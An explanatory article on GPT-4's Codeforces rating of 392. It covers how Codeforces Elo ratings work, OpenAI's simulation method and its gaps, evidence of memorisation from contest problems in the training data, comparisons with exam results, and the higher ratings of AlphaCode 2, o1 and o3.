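# GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 as a baseline for AI in competitive programming

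## What does a rating of 392 mean, and how was it calculated?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4, a large language model released in March 2023, a rating of 392 on Codeforces. Codeforces is a website that hosts competitive programming contests, in which people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles within a time limit, and rates the people who enter them. GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got 260. OpenAI placed both models below the 5th percentile of competitors. The report also includes scores on some thirty academic and professional exams, and the same table puts GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam.

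Codeforces gives its lowest title, Newbie, to anyone rated below 1200. The higher titles run from Pupil, Specialist and Expert through several grades of Master to Legendary Grandmaster, which starts at 3000. A rating of 392 is about 800 points below the minimum for Pupil.

### How Codeforces contests and ratings work

Under the default rules posted by Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers often vary both. Each problem describes a task and gives a few sample inputs and outputs. The competitor submits a complete program, and the site runs it on a larger set of hidden tests. A program earns no credit if it gives a wrong answer or runs too slowly on even one test. The competitor can try again, but failed attempts bring a penalty in points or time.

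Division 1 rounds are for higher-rated competitors and Division 2 rounds for lower-rated ones, and some rounds combine the two. Divisions 3 and 4 are easier still. In Divisions 1 and 2, each problem starts with a fixed number of points and loses some every minute, according to a scoring guide by the Codeforces user djm03178. Divisions 3 and 4 rank people by the number of problems they solve, with a penalty for time and failed attempts. Under both systems, competitors' results affect their ratings only by determining their rank.

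When Mirzayanov introduced the rating in 2010, he described it as very close to the Elo system that chess players use. If competitor A has rating $R_A$ and competitor B has rating $R_B$, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the rating formula, a competitor has a one-half chance of finishing ahead of someone with an equal rating, about 0.75 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.9 with a lead of 400. A competitor rated 392 would finish ahead of one rated 1200, a gap of 808 points, about once in 106 contests.

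A chess game has two players, but a Codeforces round can have thousands, so the site needs a further step, which Mirzayanov's *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015) describes. The site calculates each participant's expected place by adding up the probabilities that each of the others will finish ahead, then adding one. Before one Division 1 round in 2015, the top competitor, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and another, rated 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7. After the round, the site takes the geometric mean of the participant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have given the participant that mean as an expected place, and moves their rating halfway to it. The site then makes a small correction to counter rating inflation.

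If a competitor could repeat the same contest with the same result again and again, their rating would keep changing until their expected place equalled their actual place. It would then stop, because the geometric mean of two equal numbers is that number. The rating at which it stops is called the equilibrium rating.

Codeforces also rates problems on this scale, from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest. Mirzayanov set these difficulties so that a competitor has about an even chance of solving a problem at their own rating, and about a 75% chance of solving one 200 points easier.

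### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI calculated GPT-4's rating of 392 by simulating its performance in contests rather than taking the rating from a Codeforces profile. A short appendix to the technical report describes the method. OpenAI took ten recent contests, each with roughly six problems, and gave the model ten attempts at every problem. After each contest, it repeatedly applied Elo adjustments until the rating converged to its equilibrium. It simulated each contest 100 times and reported the average of the resulting 1,000 equilibrium ratings for each model.

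The appendix also reports that the model solved no problems in roughly half of the simulations, and each of those runs entered the average as a rating of 0. OpenAI remarked that these zeros made the final averages "quite low". The highest equilibrium rating on a single contest was around 1300 for GPT-4, comparable to a human Pupil, and around 1000 for GPT-3.5.

### Where the zeros come from

A made-up contest helps here. Let a model face 100 opponents who all have a rating of 1200, and let it finish ahead of ten of them. Its equilibrium rating $R$ is the one at which it would expect to beat ten in a hundred, so the formula has to give 0.1 against each opponent:

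$$10^{(1200 - R)/400} = 9, \qquad R = 1200 - 400\log_{10} 9 \approx 818$$

If the model beats only one opponent, the 9 becomes 99 and the rating is about 402. If it beats nobody, no finite rating fits, because the formula would have to give a probability of exactly 0. Under the 2015 procedure, each further replay of a last-place finish would lower the rating by about 60 points, without limit. A calculation that gives such a run a rating of 0 must therefore have a minimum, although OpenAI does not describe one.

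The floor of zero is arbitrary, because only differences between ratings matter on an Elo scale. If half of GPT-4's runs solved nothing, a floor of 400 would have raised its published rating from 392 to 592, and a floor of −400 would have lowered it to 192, with the same programs and test results.

OpenAI also averaged ratings rather than results, which affects the final number. If the model beats ten of the 100 opponents in one contest and none in the next, its equilibrium ratings are 818 and 0, which average to 409. But it has beaten ten of 200 opponents overall, and the rating that fits this record is about 689. A human's Codeforces rating behaves more like the second calculation, since a bad round lowers the rating by a limited amount and the next round starts from there.

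Ties also complicate the calculation, because real Codeforces standings tend to end with a large group of people who all have zero points. If 20 of the 100 opponents in the example had also solved nothing, and a tie counted as half a win, a scoreless run would have an equilibrium of 818, the same as for beating ten people outright. OpenAI evidently did not treat ties this way, because its scoreless runs came out at 0.

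### What the other half of the runs looked like

If exactly half of each model's simulations counted as 0, GPT-4's other runs must have averaged 784 to give its overall rating of 392, and GPT-3.5's must have averaged 520. These averages are calculated from a rounded statement. OpenAI did not publish them, nor did it give the share of zeros for each model separately. If the share was instead 40% for GPT-4 and 60% for GPT-3.5, the remaining runs averaged 653 and 650, and nearly all of the gap between the models comes from how often each solved anything. GPT-4's best single contest was 1300 and GPT-3.5's was 1000, which suggests that GPT-4 also did better when it did solve something, but these are only the extremes.

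As an estimate of ability, 784 has the opposite fault to 392, because it excludes the model's bad runs. The two can be roughly compared using the difficulty scale. Assume a round has six independent problems at difficulties 800, 1100, 1500, 1900, 2300 and 2700, which is a plausible spread for Division 2. A competitor rated 392 would have about a 9% chance of solving the easiest problem and would solve nothing in about 90% of such rounds. A competitor rated 784 would solve nothing in about 44% of them. A competitor would need a rating of about 750 to solve nothing half the time, as the models did.

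So a human who failed as often as GPT-4 did would probably have had a rating well above 392. But the estimate of 750 depends on a guess about which ten contests OpenAI used. It would be too low if they included some Division 1 rounds, where the first problem is hard enough that even a fairly good competitor would often solve nothing, and too high if they included Division 3 or 4 rounds.

### A live account: cf_chat_gpt

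A Codeforces member had already begun to try the experiment in real contests, entering rated rounds under the username cf_chat_gpt and submitting unedited programs written by OpenAI's models. In *ChatGPT Rating Experiment* (2023), posted on 4 February, the member reported a rating of 737 after three contests and doubted that it would go any higher. *GPT-4 Rating* (cf_chat_gpt, 2023), posted on 13 April, a month after GPT-4 came out, reported a maximum of 797 after nine contests.

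The match with 784 is mostly a coincidence. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 was used in the first three of the nine contests. The human operator, cf_chat_gpt, also coached the models a fair amount, with four or five retries per problem on average. The operator asked for brute-force solutions, dynamic programming (a technique that builds an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems) or faster code, switched between C++ and Python, and returned compilation errors and wrong outputs for the models to fix, but gave no hints about the solution itself.

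Even so, the account solved only six problems in nine contests: one across six Division 2 rounds, one in a Division 3 round and four across two Division 4 rounds. Another nine programs passed the first tests but later exceeded the time limit. The models could often find the slow, obvious method but not the fast one the problem required. The operator also noticed that GPT-4 often could not work out what its own program would print for a given input, and that it had no way to run the code to check.

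The account solved one problem in six Division 2 rounds, so it solved nothing in at least five of them. That is a worse record than OpenAI's "roughly 50%", and it is a reason not to read too much into 784. But six rounds is a small sample, and the older models may have played up to half of them.

Codeforces's special rules for new accounts also make 797 hard to compare with other ratings. Under the system Mirzayanov announced in 2020, a new account displays a rating of 0, but the site uses 1400 to calculate its gains and losses. Over the first six rounds, the site adds 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating, 1400 in all, after which the two ratings are equal.

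By these rules, the account's displayed rating of 737 after three contests consisted of 1100 points of automatic additions minus 363 points of real losses. The underlying rating, which the site used for its calculations, was 1400 − 363 = 1037. After nine contests the two numbers had merged, and the account's maximum was 797, so the underlying rating had dropped by at least 240 points during the six contests that GPT-4 played. This drop does not mean that GPT-4 was worse than its predecessor, because an entrant who starts at 1400 and belongs far below it will keep falling for many rounds, and nine may not have been enough to reach the bottom. An equilibrium rating is the level at which the fall would end. Had the account kept playing at the same level, it would probably have settled below 797.

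Under the same rules, a newcomer who displays 392 after a first contest has lost 108 points from the hidden 1400 and has an underlying rating of 1292. One commenter below Mirzayanov's announcement complained that a person who solved nothing in a first contest would still display about 350, whereas OpenAI's simulated competitor got 0 for the same performance. OpenAI does not say which group of competitors its percentile is based on. If it used the displayed ratings of all accounts, the bottom few percent would include newcomers whose displayed ratings were still below their underlying ones. A competitor whose rating had settled at 392 would rank even lower among only those people who have played at least six rounds.

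### Gaps in OpenAI's account

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is that it does not name the ten contests or give their divisions. Without those details, nobody outside the company can rerun the test, see which problems GPT-4 solved, or repeat OpenAI's check, in which it found no overlap between the contest problems and the model's training data.

OpenAI also does not explain how it turned a set of solved problems into a place in the standings. In a Division 2 round, a correct program earns more points the earlier it is submitted, so a model that writes a program in seconds could collect nearly full points for anything it solves. Anyone simulating a contest has to choose a submission time and a penalty for the failed attempts before the successful one. With ten attempts per problem, these choices could move a model past many people who solved the same number of problems. It is also unclear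 whether the ten attempts were independent or the model saw the result of one before it wrote the next. When OpenAI rated the later model GPT-4o at 808 in September 2024, it said its evaluation closely matched competition rules, in an announcement quoted by the Codeforces user sberens, but the 2023 appendix includes no such statement.

The rating also lacks an error bar. Running each contest 100 times reduces the effect of chance in the programs GPT-4 wrote, but not in which ten contests OpenAI picked. The size of that second effect depends on how the zeros were distributed across the contests. If GPT-4 solved nothing in five contests, every time, and averaged 784 in the other five, the standard error of the mean would be about 131 points, almost exactly the difference between GPT-4's 392 and GPT-3.5's 260. If the zeros were spread evenly over all ten contests, the error would be much smaller.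 OpenAI did not publish the ten separate averages needed to calculate it.

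## Why did GPT-4 do well on exams and badly on Codeforces?

Most of the other exam results that OpenAI published alongside the 392 are much better. GPT-4 did well on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, on the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, and on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. But it had middling and poor results too:

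| Test | GPT-4's score | Percentile among human test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 169 out of 170 | about 99th |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 87 out of 150 | 99th to 100th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 out of 400 | about 90th |
| LSAT | 163 | about 88th |
| AMC 12 | 60 out of 150 | 45th to 66th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
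| AMC 10 | 30 out of 150 | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces | 392 | below 5th |

The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are multiple-choice mathematics contests for US school students, with 25 questions each. GPT-4's score of 30 on the AMC 10 means five right answers, the average result of guessing randomly among five options. It got ten right on the AMC 12, which is for older students, so a good part of the difference between the two scores may be luck. OpenAI had to extrapolate the AMC percentiles from an earlier year's results.

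The only other programming problems in the table are from LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems (76%), 21 of 80 medium ones (26%) and 3 of 45 hard ones (7%). It could therefore write working programs for many short, standard tasks, but it did worse on problems where the main difficulty is finding a method, in mathematics as well as in programming.

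### Who else took the tests

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends on which test-takers it is compared with. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th-percentile figure to score charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. Among July test-takers, GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez also estimated that it would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and about the 45th among those who passed (the paper's abstract gives 48th). These two estimates assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

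GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam than on the essays. Martínez put it at the 79th percentile of first-time takers on multiple choice and the 42nd on the essays. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, close to the original 75.7%. The essay score is less certain because the original graders were lawyers who reported no training in bar exam grading and no formal rubric. The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject the lower percentile, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, an article on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress.

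If Martínez is right, the gap between the bar exam and Codeforces shrinks from at least 85 percentile points to about 57 when GPT-4 is measured against first-time takers, or about 40 against those who passed. The remaining gap is still large, but part of it may also come from the comparison group. Law graduates have to take the bar exam to get a licence, whereas people enter Codeforces contests because they like them, and many practise for years. If every computer science student had to enter a round, GPT-4's percentile would probably rise.

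Strong competitors cannot be the whole reason, though. The students in the Biology Olympiad semifinal had qualified through an earlier round, and GPT-4 still finished above nearly all of them. The strength of Codeforces competitors also cannot explain why GPT-4 solved no problems in roughly half of its simulated contests.

### Old problems and new ones

GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, and OpenAI tested it on recent contests. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems from the easiest category. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

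Huang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in December 2023, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The share of easy problems it solved fell from 81.42% before the cutoff to 11.73% after it. The share fell from 43.72% to zero on medium problems and from 11.41% to zero on hard ones. Horace He's result was somewhat more clear-cut than these rates would suggest. A model with an 81% chance of solving each old problem would solve all ten about 13% of the time, and one with a 12% chance on each new problem would miss all ten about 29% of the time.

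The figures from Huang and colleagues also offer a rough check on OpenAI's statement that about half of its simulations ended with nothing solved. Given five tries, GPT-4 solved 20.09% of the new easy problems at least once. Suppose that a contest has two such problems, that the outcomes are independent, and that everything else is too hard. GPT-4 would then solve neither about 64% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.2009)^2 \approx 0.64$$

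OpenAI allowed ten tries, which should lower this figure. If the second five tries were as productive as the first five, it would fall to about 41%. They were probably less productive, because GPT-4 seems to have solved some problems on most tries and others on almost none. If it had had the same 11.73% chance on every try at every problem, it would have solved 46% of them within five tries, not 20%. The figure should therefore be between 41% and 64%, which fits OpenAI's "roughly 50%". Neither OpenAI nor Huang and colleagues made this calculation, and it assumes two easy problems per contest, which is a guess. With three, the range would be 26% to 51%.

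By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's published rating would have been far higher than 392 if the simulations had used old contests. With an 81.42% chance of solving each easy problem, it would have missed both in only about 3% of simulations, even with a single try at each, so the average would have included very few zeros.

### Does the fall at the cutoff prove memorisation?

The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 had seen the old problems and their solutions during training, since Codeforces publishes competitors' programs after each contest. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues looked for more specific evidence of this in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They gave GPT-4 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and recorded the share of tests that its programs passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on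 GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

Among problems published before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after Roberts and colleagues controlled for difficulty. The odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions. For later problems, there was no association. If popular problems were easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss, the association should have appeared after the cutoff too.

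However, the effect is small. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as many mentions were associated with only about 11% higher odds. That is far too little to explain a fall from 81% to 12%, although GitHub mentions are a crude measure of how often a solution appeared in the training data. GPT-4 also did worse on harder problems both before and after the cutoff, which Roberts and colleagues take as evidence that memory was not the only factor.

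The problems might also have changed. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a later version of the same paper, Roberts and colleagues compared the topics and difficulty ratings of problems from before and after the cutoff and found no significant difference. They could not rule out a hidden change. Difficulty ratings would be a poor way to find one because they reflect how hard a problem is for people, and a new style of problem could be harder only for language models.

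Something like this may have happened later. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a test built on programming contest problems, reports that the ratings of three newer models, o3-mini, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped sharply on the most recent contests. One explanation it offers is that problem-setters had begun to choose tasks that are hard for language models, to prevent people from cheating with them. This is unlikely to explain GPT-4's drop on problems from late 2021, because setters had no reason to do so until ChatGPT was released more than a year later.

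The fall was also sudden. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 article in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's computer science newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes a test on problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The article does not give the number of problems, but a gradual change in contest style would be unlikely to cause such a difference within a week. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, without internet access.

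Two later experiments altered the problems instead of only comparing dates. In one, *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. Models do worse on the problems published after their training cutoffs. When a language model reworded the problems but kept the same solutions, this drop disappeared. If the newer problems had needed harder reasoning, rewording should not have removed the difference. Zhang and colleagues think the models no longer recognised the text. Their result also means that a model can have trained on the material even if its scores don't drop after its cutoff.

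*AlgoBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on published problems and on altered versions of them. Its success rate on the originals fell from 82.4% for problems from 2020 to 63.8% for problems from 2024. The gap between the originals and the altered versions shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1, which implies that the success rate on the altered versions fell from 44.2% to 40.7%. The decline was therefore only 3.5 points on the altered versions, compared with 18.6 on the originals.

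Memorisation is by far the most likely main reason GPT-4 did worse on Codeforces problems published after its training cutoff, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data. Memorisation explains why GPT-4 did well on old problems, but it did not inflate the 392 rating, which came from new ones.

### Had GPT-4 seen the exam questions?

If memory helped that much on old programming problems, it may have helped on exams too. OpenAI checked for this by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each question, with spaces and symbols removed, and searching for them in the training data. OpenAI counted a question as contaminated if any string turned up, then rescored the exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

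The check flagged 39% of the LSAT questions and 25% of the GRE Verbal questions, but none from the bar exam, LeetCode or Codeforces. Removing the flagged questions usually made little difference to GPT-4's scores. On the LSAT, it raised the score from 163 to 169, because GPT-4 had answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the others. If it had memorised the answers to the flagged questions, one would expect it to have done better on them.

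OpenAI acknowledges that its check for test questions in the training data can miss a match if the wording differs slightly, and that it also produces false alarms. The check compares only the questions, so a flagged question may have been in the training data without its solution. OpenAI did not check the much smaller dataset it used to fine-tune the model. AI Snake Oil calls the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers.

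GPT-4's results on the AP exams, which US school students take for college credit, are better evidence that it could handle new exam questions. For the written parts, OpenAI used the questions from 2022, after the training cutoff. GPT-4 earned 85% of the points in biology and 65% in macroeconomics, with no flagged questions in either, and 50% in calculus. OpenAI marked the answers itself, using the official guidelines, but the scores show no sign of a collapse like the one on Codeforces.

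So newness alone does not explain the contrast. A new biology question mostly tests facts and ideas that were in textbooks long before 2021, and GPT-4 could draw on that reading in an exam that people take closed-book. A good contest problem also relies on known techniques, but its author tries to ensure that nobody can solve it by recalling a standard answer.

### All-or-nothing marking

Unlike Codeforces, exams also give credit for partly correct work. A candidate can pass the bar exam while getting a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and an essay with a mistake still earns points.

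Partial credit for passing most of the tests would have done little for GPT-4 on Codeforces, because most of its programs were not nearly right. Huang and colleagues found that about 70% of its errors were wrong answers on the first test, which on Codeforces is normally a sample from the problem statement. Like Codeforces, LeetCode requires a program to pass every test, and GPT-4 still solved three-quarters of the easy problems there.

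The format also hurts GPT-4 less directly, because a mistake early in a program can ruin everything that depends on it. Bar exam questions are mostly separate, so a wrong answer to one rarely affects the others. GPT-4 got about 76% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right. If a contest problem required five independent steps and GPT-4 had the same 76% chance on each, it would solve the problem only about 25% of the time.

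### Reasoning in many steps

A person who gets stuck on a contest problem can try an idea, find an example that breaks it and start again. GPT-4's training did little to prepare it for this. OpenAI trained it to predict text, with some mathematics problems mixed into the data, and then fine-tuned it on human judgements of its answers. The fine-tuning barely changed its average score on the multiple-choice sections of exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

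GPT-4 could often answer exam questions correctly after writing only a short explanation. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI showed it examples with worked explanations and had it write an explanation before choosing a letter. Martínez found that a prompt of this kind raised its accuracy on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions from 70.9%, when it was simply asked for an answer, to 79.5%. Huang and colleagues found no consistent improvement on Codeforces problems from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

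This result alone could mean either that GPT-4's weakness was not in reasoning or that a prompt cannot bring out a skill that training never developed. The much higher ratings of later models trained to reason at length favour the second explanation. That explanation would also account for the difference between old and new problems, since a model that has memorised a solution does not have to work one out.

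## How do the ratings of AlphaCode 2, o1 and o3 compare with 392?

GPT-4's low rating pleased some competitors. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released the model, hxu10 (2023) posted its exam results on Codeforces and was "proud to say" that competitive programming would be one of ChatGPT's hardest obstacles. In the comments, one person called an AI rating of 2000 "an overreach", and another expected it in less than five years. A third guessed that the first model to reach 2000 would be trained specifically for competitive programming, not a general language model. One sceptic thought AI might learn to solve routine problems but not those that need an original observation. The same person said it would become interesting when an AI performed like an Expert or a Candidate Master, titles that start at 1600 and 1900.

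GPT-4's rating of 392 was not the best AI result at the time. AlphaCode, a specialised system that DeepMind announced in February 2022, had already done much better. It used language models trained on public code and fine-tuned on contest problems to write a huge number of programs for each problem, then filtered them down to ten. *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (DeepMind, 2022) reports that simulations of ten recent contests put the system in the top 54% of participants, close to the median. GPT-4's low score was that of a general-purpose model used without generating and filtering programs in this way.

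### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind published the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out. AlphaCode 2 used several copies of Gemini Pro, a general-purpose Google language model, fine-tuned on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million programs written by people.

For each problem, these models generated up to a million programs. The system ran each one on the sample test in the problem statement and discarded about 95% of them, leaving about 50,000. Another model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them, since these were probably versions of the same solution. It kept the ten largest groups. A second fine-tuned Gemini Pro scored each program on how likely it was to be correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each group until one passed or all ten had failed.

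AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants.

GPT-4 also had ten attempts per problem, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were chosen from a million candidates. Google DeepMind found that AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match the 25% of problems solved by the original AlphaCode, and that its performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs. If that trend continued down to ten programs, AlphaCode 2 would solve about 20% of the problems, or a little over one per contest. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of its simulated contests. The comparison is loose because the contests differ, but it suggests that a good part of AlphaCode 2's lead came from fine-tuning on contest problems rather than from mass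 sampling.

Google DeepMind placed AlphaCode 2 between Expert and Candidate Master but did not publish a rating. Horace He, who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, found the accounts that the team had used for its tests and reconstructed the results of 11 of the 12 contests. These results gave an average rating of 1630, which he rounded to about 1650, near the bottom of the Expert range.

AlphaCode 2's results varied widely between contests. It earned 1104 in one where it solved three problems, and 2196 in another where people who solved the same problems more slowly earned as little as 1640. One commenter preferred the median to the average and suggested 1778. Most of the problems AlphaCode 2 solved were easy. Only five had a difficulty above 1600, and four of those were between 1700 and 2200.

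The fifth problem had a difficulty of 3200, and Horace He worried that its solution had leaked into the training data. Rémi Leblond, who led the project, replied that the team had checked for the problem, its solutions and its tutorial and found none of them. He added that the fine-tuning data ended before the contest, and that the models solved this problem several orders of magnitude less often than problems they had trained on. If the solve rate was that much lower, it is fairly good evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised a solution should reproduce it often.

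Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. Eleven were Division 2 rounds and one was a combined round. The latest was from June, although the team ran its tests in October and November, and the selection skipped some contests in between. The organisers of one chosen round announced partway through that it would not count towards ratings, so many people probably stopped trying.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

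In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it to work through a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, got a rating of 808 (11th percentile). An early version of o1, called o1-preview, got 1258 (62nd), and o1 itself got 1673 (89th).

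According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck. OpenAI also trained it to write and run code, so it could test a program before submitting it. GPT-4 lacked these abilities in 2023.

A small independent test of o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had rated at 1650, fits these ratings. In the discussion that sberens started on Codeforces, a user gave the model five problems of difficulty 1600. It solved three, each on the first try, which is about as many as a person rated 1650 would be expected to solve. The user could not rule out that the model had seen the solutions.

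OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added two stronger systems. The first, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with further training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Its Codeforces rating was 1807, which rose to 2092 when OpenAI rejected every program that failed the public sample tests. A fuller selection strategy, similar to AlphaCode 2's, raised the rating to 2214, a total gain of 407 points with no change to the model.

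The other system, o3, had a rating of 2724, at the 99.8th percentile. OpenAI had reported 2727 when it announced the model in December 2024, and a later OpenAI chart shows 2706 for o3 with tools.

Through reinforcement learning, o3 learned a way to check its work that OpenAI had not designed for it. When it was unclear whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a second one that was slow but simple enough to trust. It then ran both on small inputs, such as random strings of at most four letters, and compared the outputs. A commenter in the 2023 thread had suggested that people do the same with ChatGPT.

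But o3 still had help with selection. It wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function picked the ten to submit. OpenAI published the results for each of the 102 problems in its 12 test contests, and adding them up shows how much this mattered:

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | about 46 (expected) |
| Ten, chosen at random | about 62 (expected) |
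| One, chosen by the scoring function | 62 |
| Up to ten, chosen by the scoring function | 73 |

A single program was right a little under half the time, and extra attempts and selection added 27 solved problems. The published rating of 2724 is for the method in the last row. With one program per problem, o3 would have been a weaker competitor, but it would still have solved far more problems than GPT-4.

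The sceptics of 2023 were proved wrong within two years. AlphaCode 2 reached the Expert range nine months after GPT-4's release, and o3 passed 2000 after 21 months. It is harder to judge the guess about a specialised model. OpenAI had built o1-ioi by September 2024, and with good selection it was rated above 2000. But OpenAI did not publish those higher ratings until February 2025, after it had announced o3, a general-purpose model, at 2727.

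In the September 2024 discussion, a commenter still doubted that a system could become a grandmaster by generating 1,000 solutions and narrowing them down to ten, because hard problems need many correct steps in a row. Three months later OpenAI announced o3, which used almost exactly that method and was rated more than 300 points above the minimum for Grandmaster. The commenter's argument would have been sound for quick guesses, but o3 reasoned at length before writing each program.

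### Does speed inflate the ratings?

raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, calculated what o3 would need for a rating of 2727 if it worked so fast that it lost almost no points for time. The calculation covered eight recent Division 1 and combined rounds and assumed that the model solved problems in order of difficulty, each in the first minute and on the first attempt.

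In Division 1-only rounds, the model would need to solve the problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time and have a 60% to 80% chance of solving the next ones, rated 2100 to 2400. It would not have to solve any problem rated near 2700. One failed attempt on every problem would raise the required chances by only about ten percentage points.

OpenAI had not explained how it handled time when raoxj wrote this, but its 2025 paper does. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, which removes the advantage raoxj described. OpenAI adds that o3 would have received a higher rating if scored on its actual thinking time, provided it had enough computers to write all its programs at once.

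The results for individual problems also show that o3 could solve hard ones, including 11 of the 35 with a difficulty of 2700 or more. It solved nine of the 12 problems between 2600 and 2800, while a person rated 2724 would be expected to solve about six. It was less consistent on easier problems. In one Division 1 round, it solved a problem of difficulty 2800 but missed one of 2000, for which only one of its 1,162 programs was correct.

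o3 still has one advantage over human contestants. A person who spends an hour on a hard problem has an hour less for the rest, but o3 could get a typical human score on every problem it solved, even if no human would have had time to solve them all in one contest.

### How the methods differ

GPT-4, AlphaCode 2 and o3 all had ten attempts per problem, but little else was the same:

| | GPT-4 | AlphaCode 2 | o3 |
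|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 10, not named | 11 Division 2, 1 combined | 4 Division 1, 8 combined |
| Programs to choose from | not stated | up to 1 million | 1,162 |
| Treatment of time | not stated | submissions spread over two hours | median score of human solvers |
| Rating | average of 1,000 equilibrium ratings | none published; about 1630 to 1650 by Horace He's estimate | maximum-likelihood fit |
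| Percentile among | not stated | contest entrants | active Codeforces competitors |

OpenAI describes o3's test contests as Division 1, but eight of the 12 were combined rounds that began with problems of difficulty 800 or 900. The pure Division 1 rounds never began with a problem easier than 1300. This difference matters most for weak models like GPT-4o, which have a fair chance of solving at least one problem in a combined round but very little chance in a pure Division 1 round.

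A maximum-likelihood fit looks for the single rating that makes the model's places in all the contests most probable. A contest in which the model solves nothing pulls this rating down, but it does not enter an average as a zero, as it did for GPT-4. OpenAI's paper prints the chance that competitor A finishes ahead of competitor B as

$$\frac{1}{10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

without the "1 +" that belongs in the denominator. As printed, the formula gives two equal competitors a probability of 1 each, and a stronger competitor a probability above 1. It is almost certainly a misprint, because OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human competitors.

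The percentiles for AlphaCode 2 and o1 seem to be more comparable than their definitions suggest. Horace He's estimate of 1650 for AlphaCode 2 is only slightly below o1's 1673, which OpenAI placed at the 89th percentile of human competitors. AlphaCode 2's percentile is based on beating 85% of the entrants in rounds that included Division 2, which should be easier than beating 85% of everyone active on the site because Division 2 rounds leave out most of the strongest competitors.

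In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how far such choices can move a rating. They rated five newer models with one method on 37 contests from 2025. DeepSeek v3.1 got 2070 in Division 2 rounds and 948 in Division 4 rounds, although each division had only two contests. In one Division 1 contest, its rating changed by 1,348 points between two runs because it solved one problem in the first and none in the second. GPT-4's rating had the same weakness, since it solved nothing in so many of its runs.

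The order of submissions usually mattered less. Zheng and colleagues compared submitting the correct program first with submitting it after all the failed ones. The largest difference in rating was 394 points, but for DeepSeek v3.1 the average was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. They also note that DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, was reported to have a rating of 2029 at its release and 1530 later.

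GPT-4o's own rating depends on the test as well. LiveCodeBench Pro put it at 592 in 2025, 216 points below OpenAI's figure.

### Who used 392 as a baseline?

Google DeepMind compared AlphaCode 2 with the original AlphaCode rather than with GPT-4's 392, and said of generally available AI systems only that they did poorly in such contests. OpenAI started its series of ratings with GPT-4o's 808 and did not publish a new rating for the original GPT-4.

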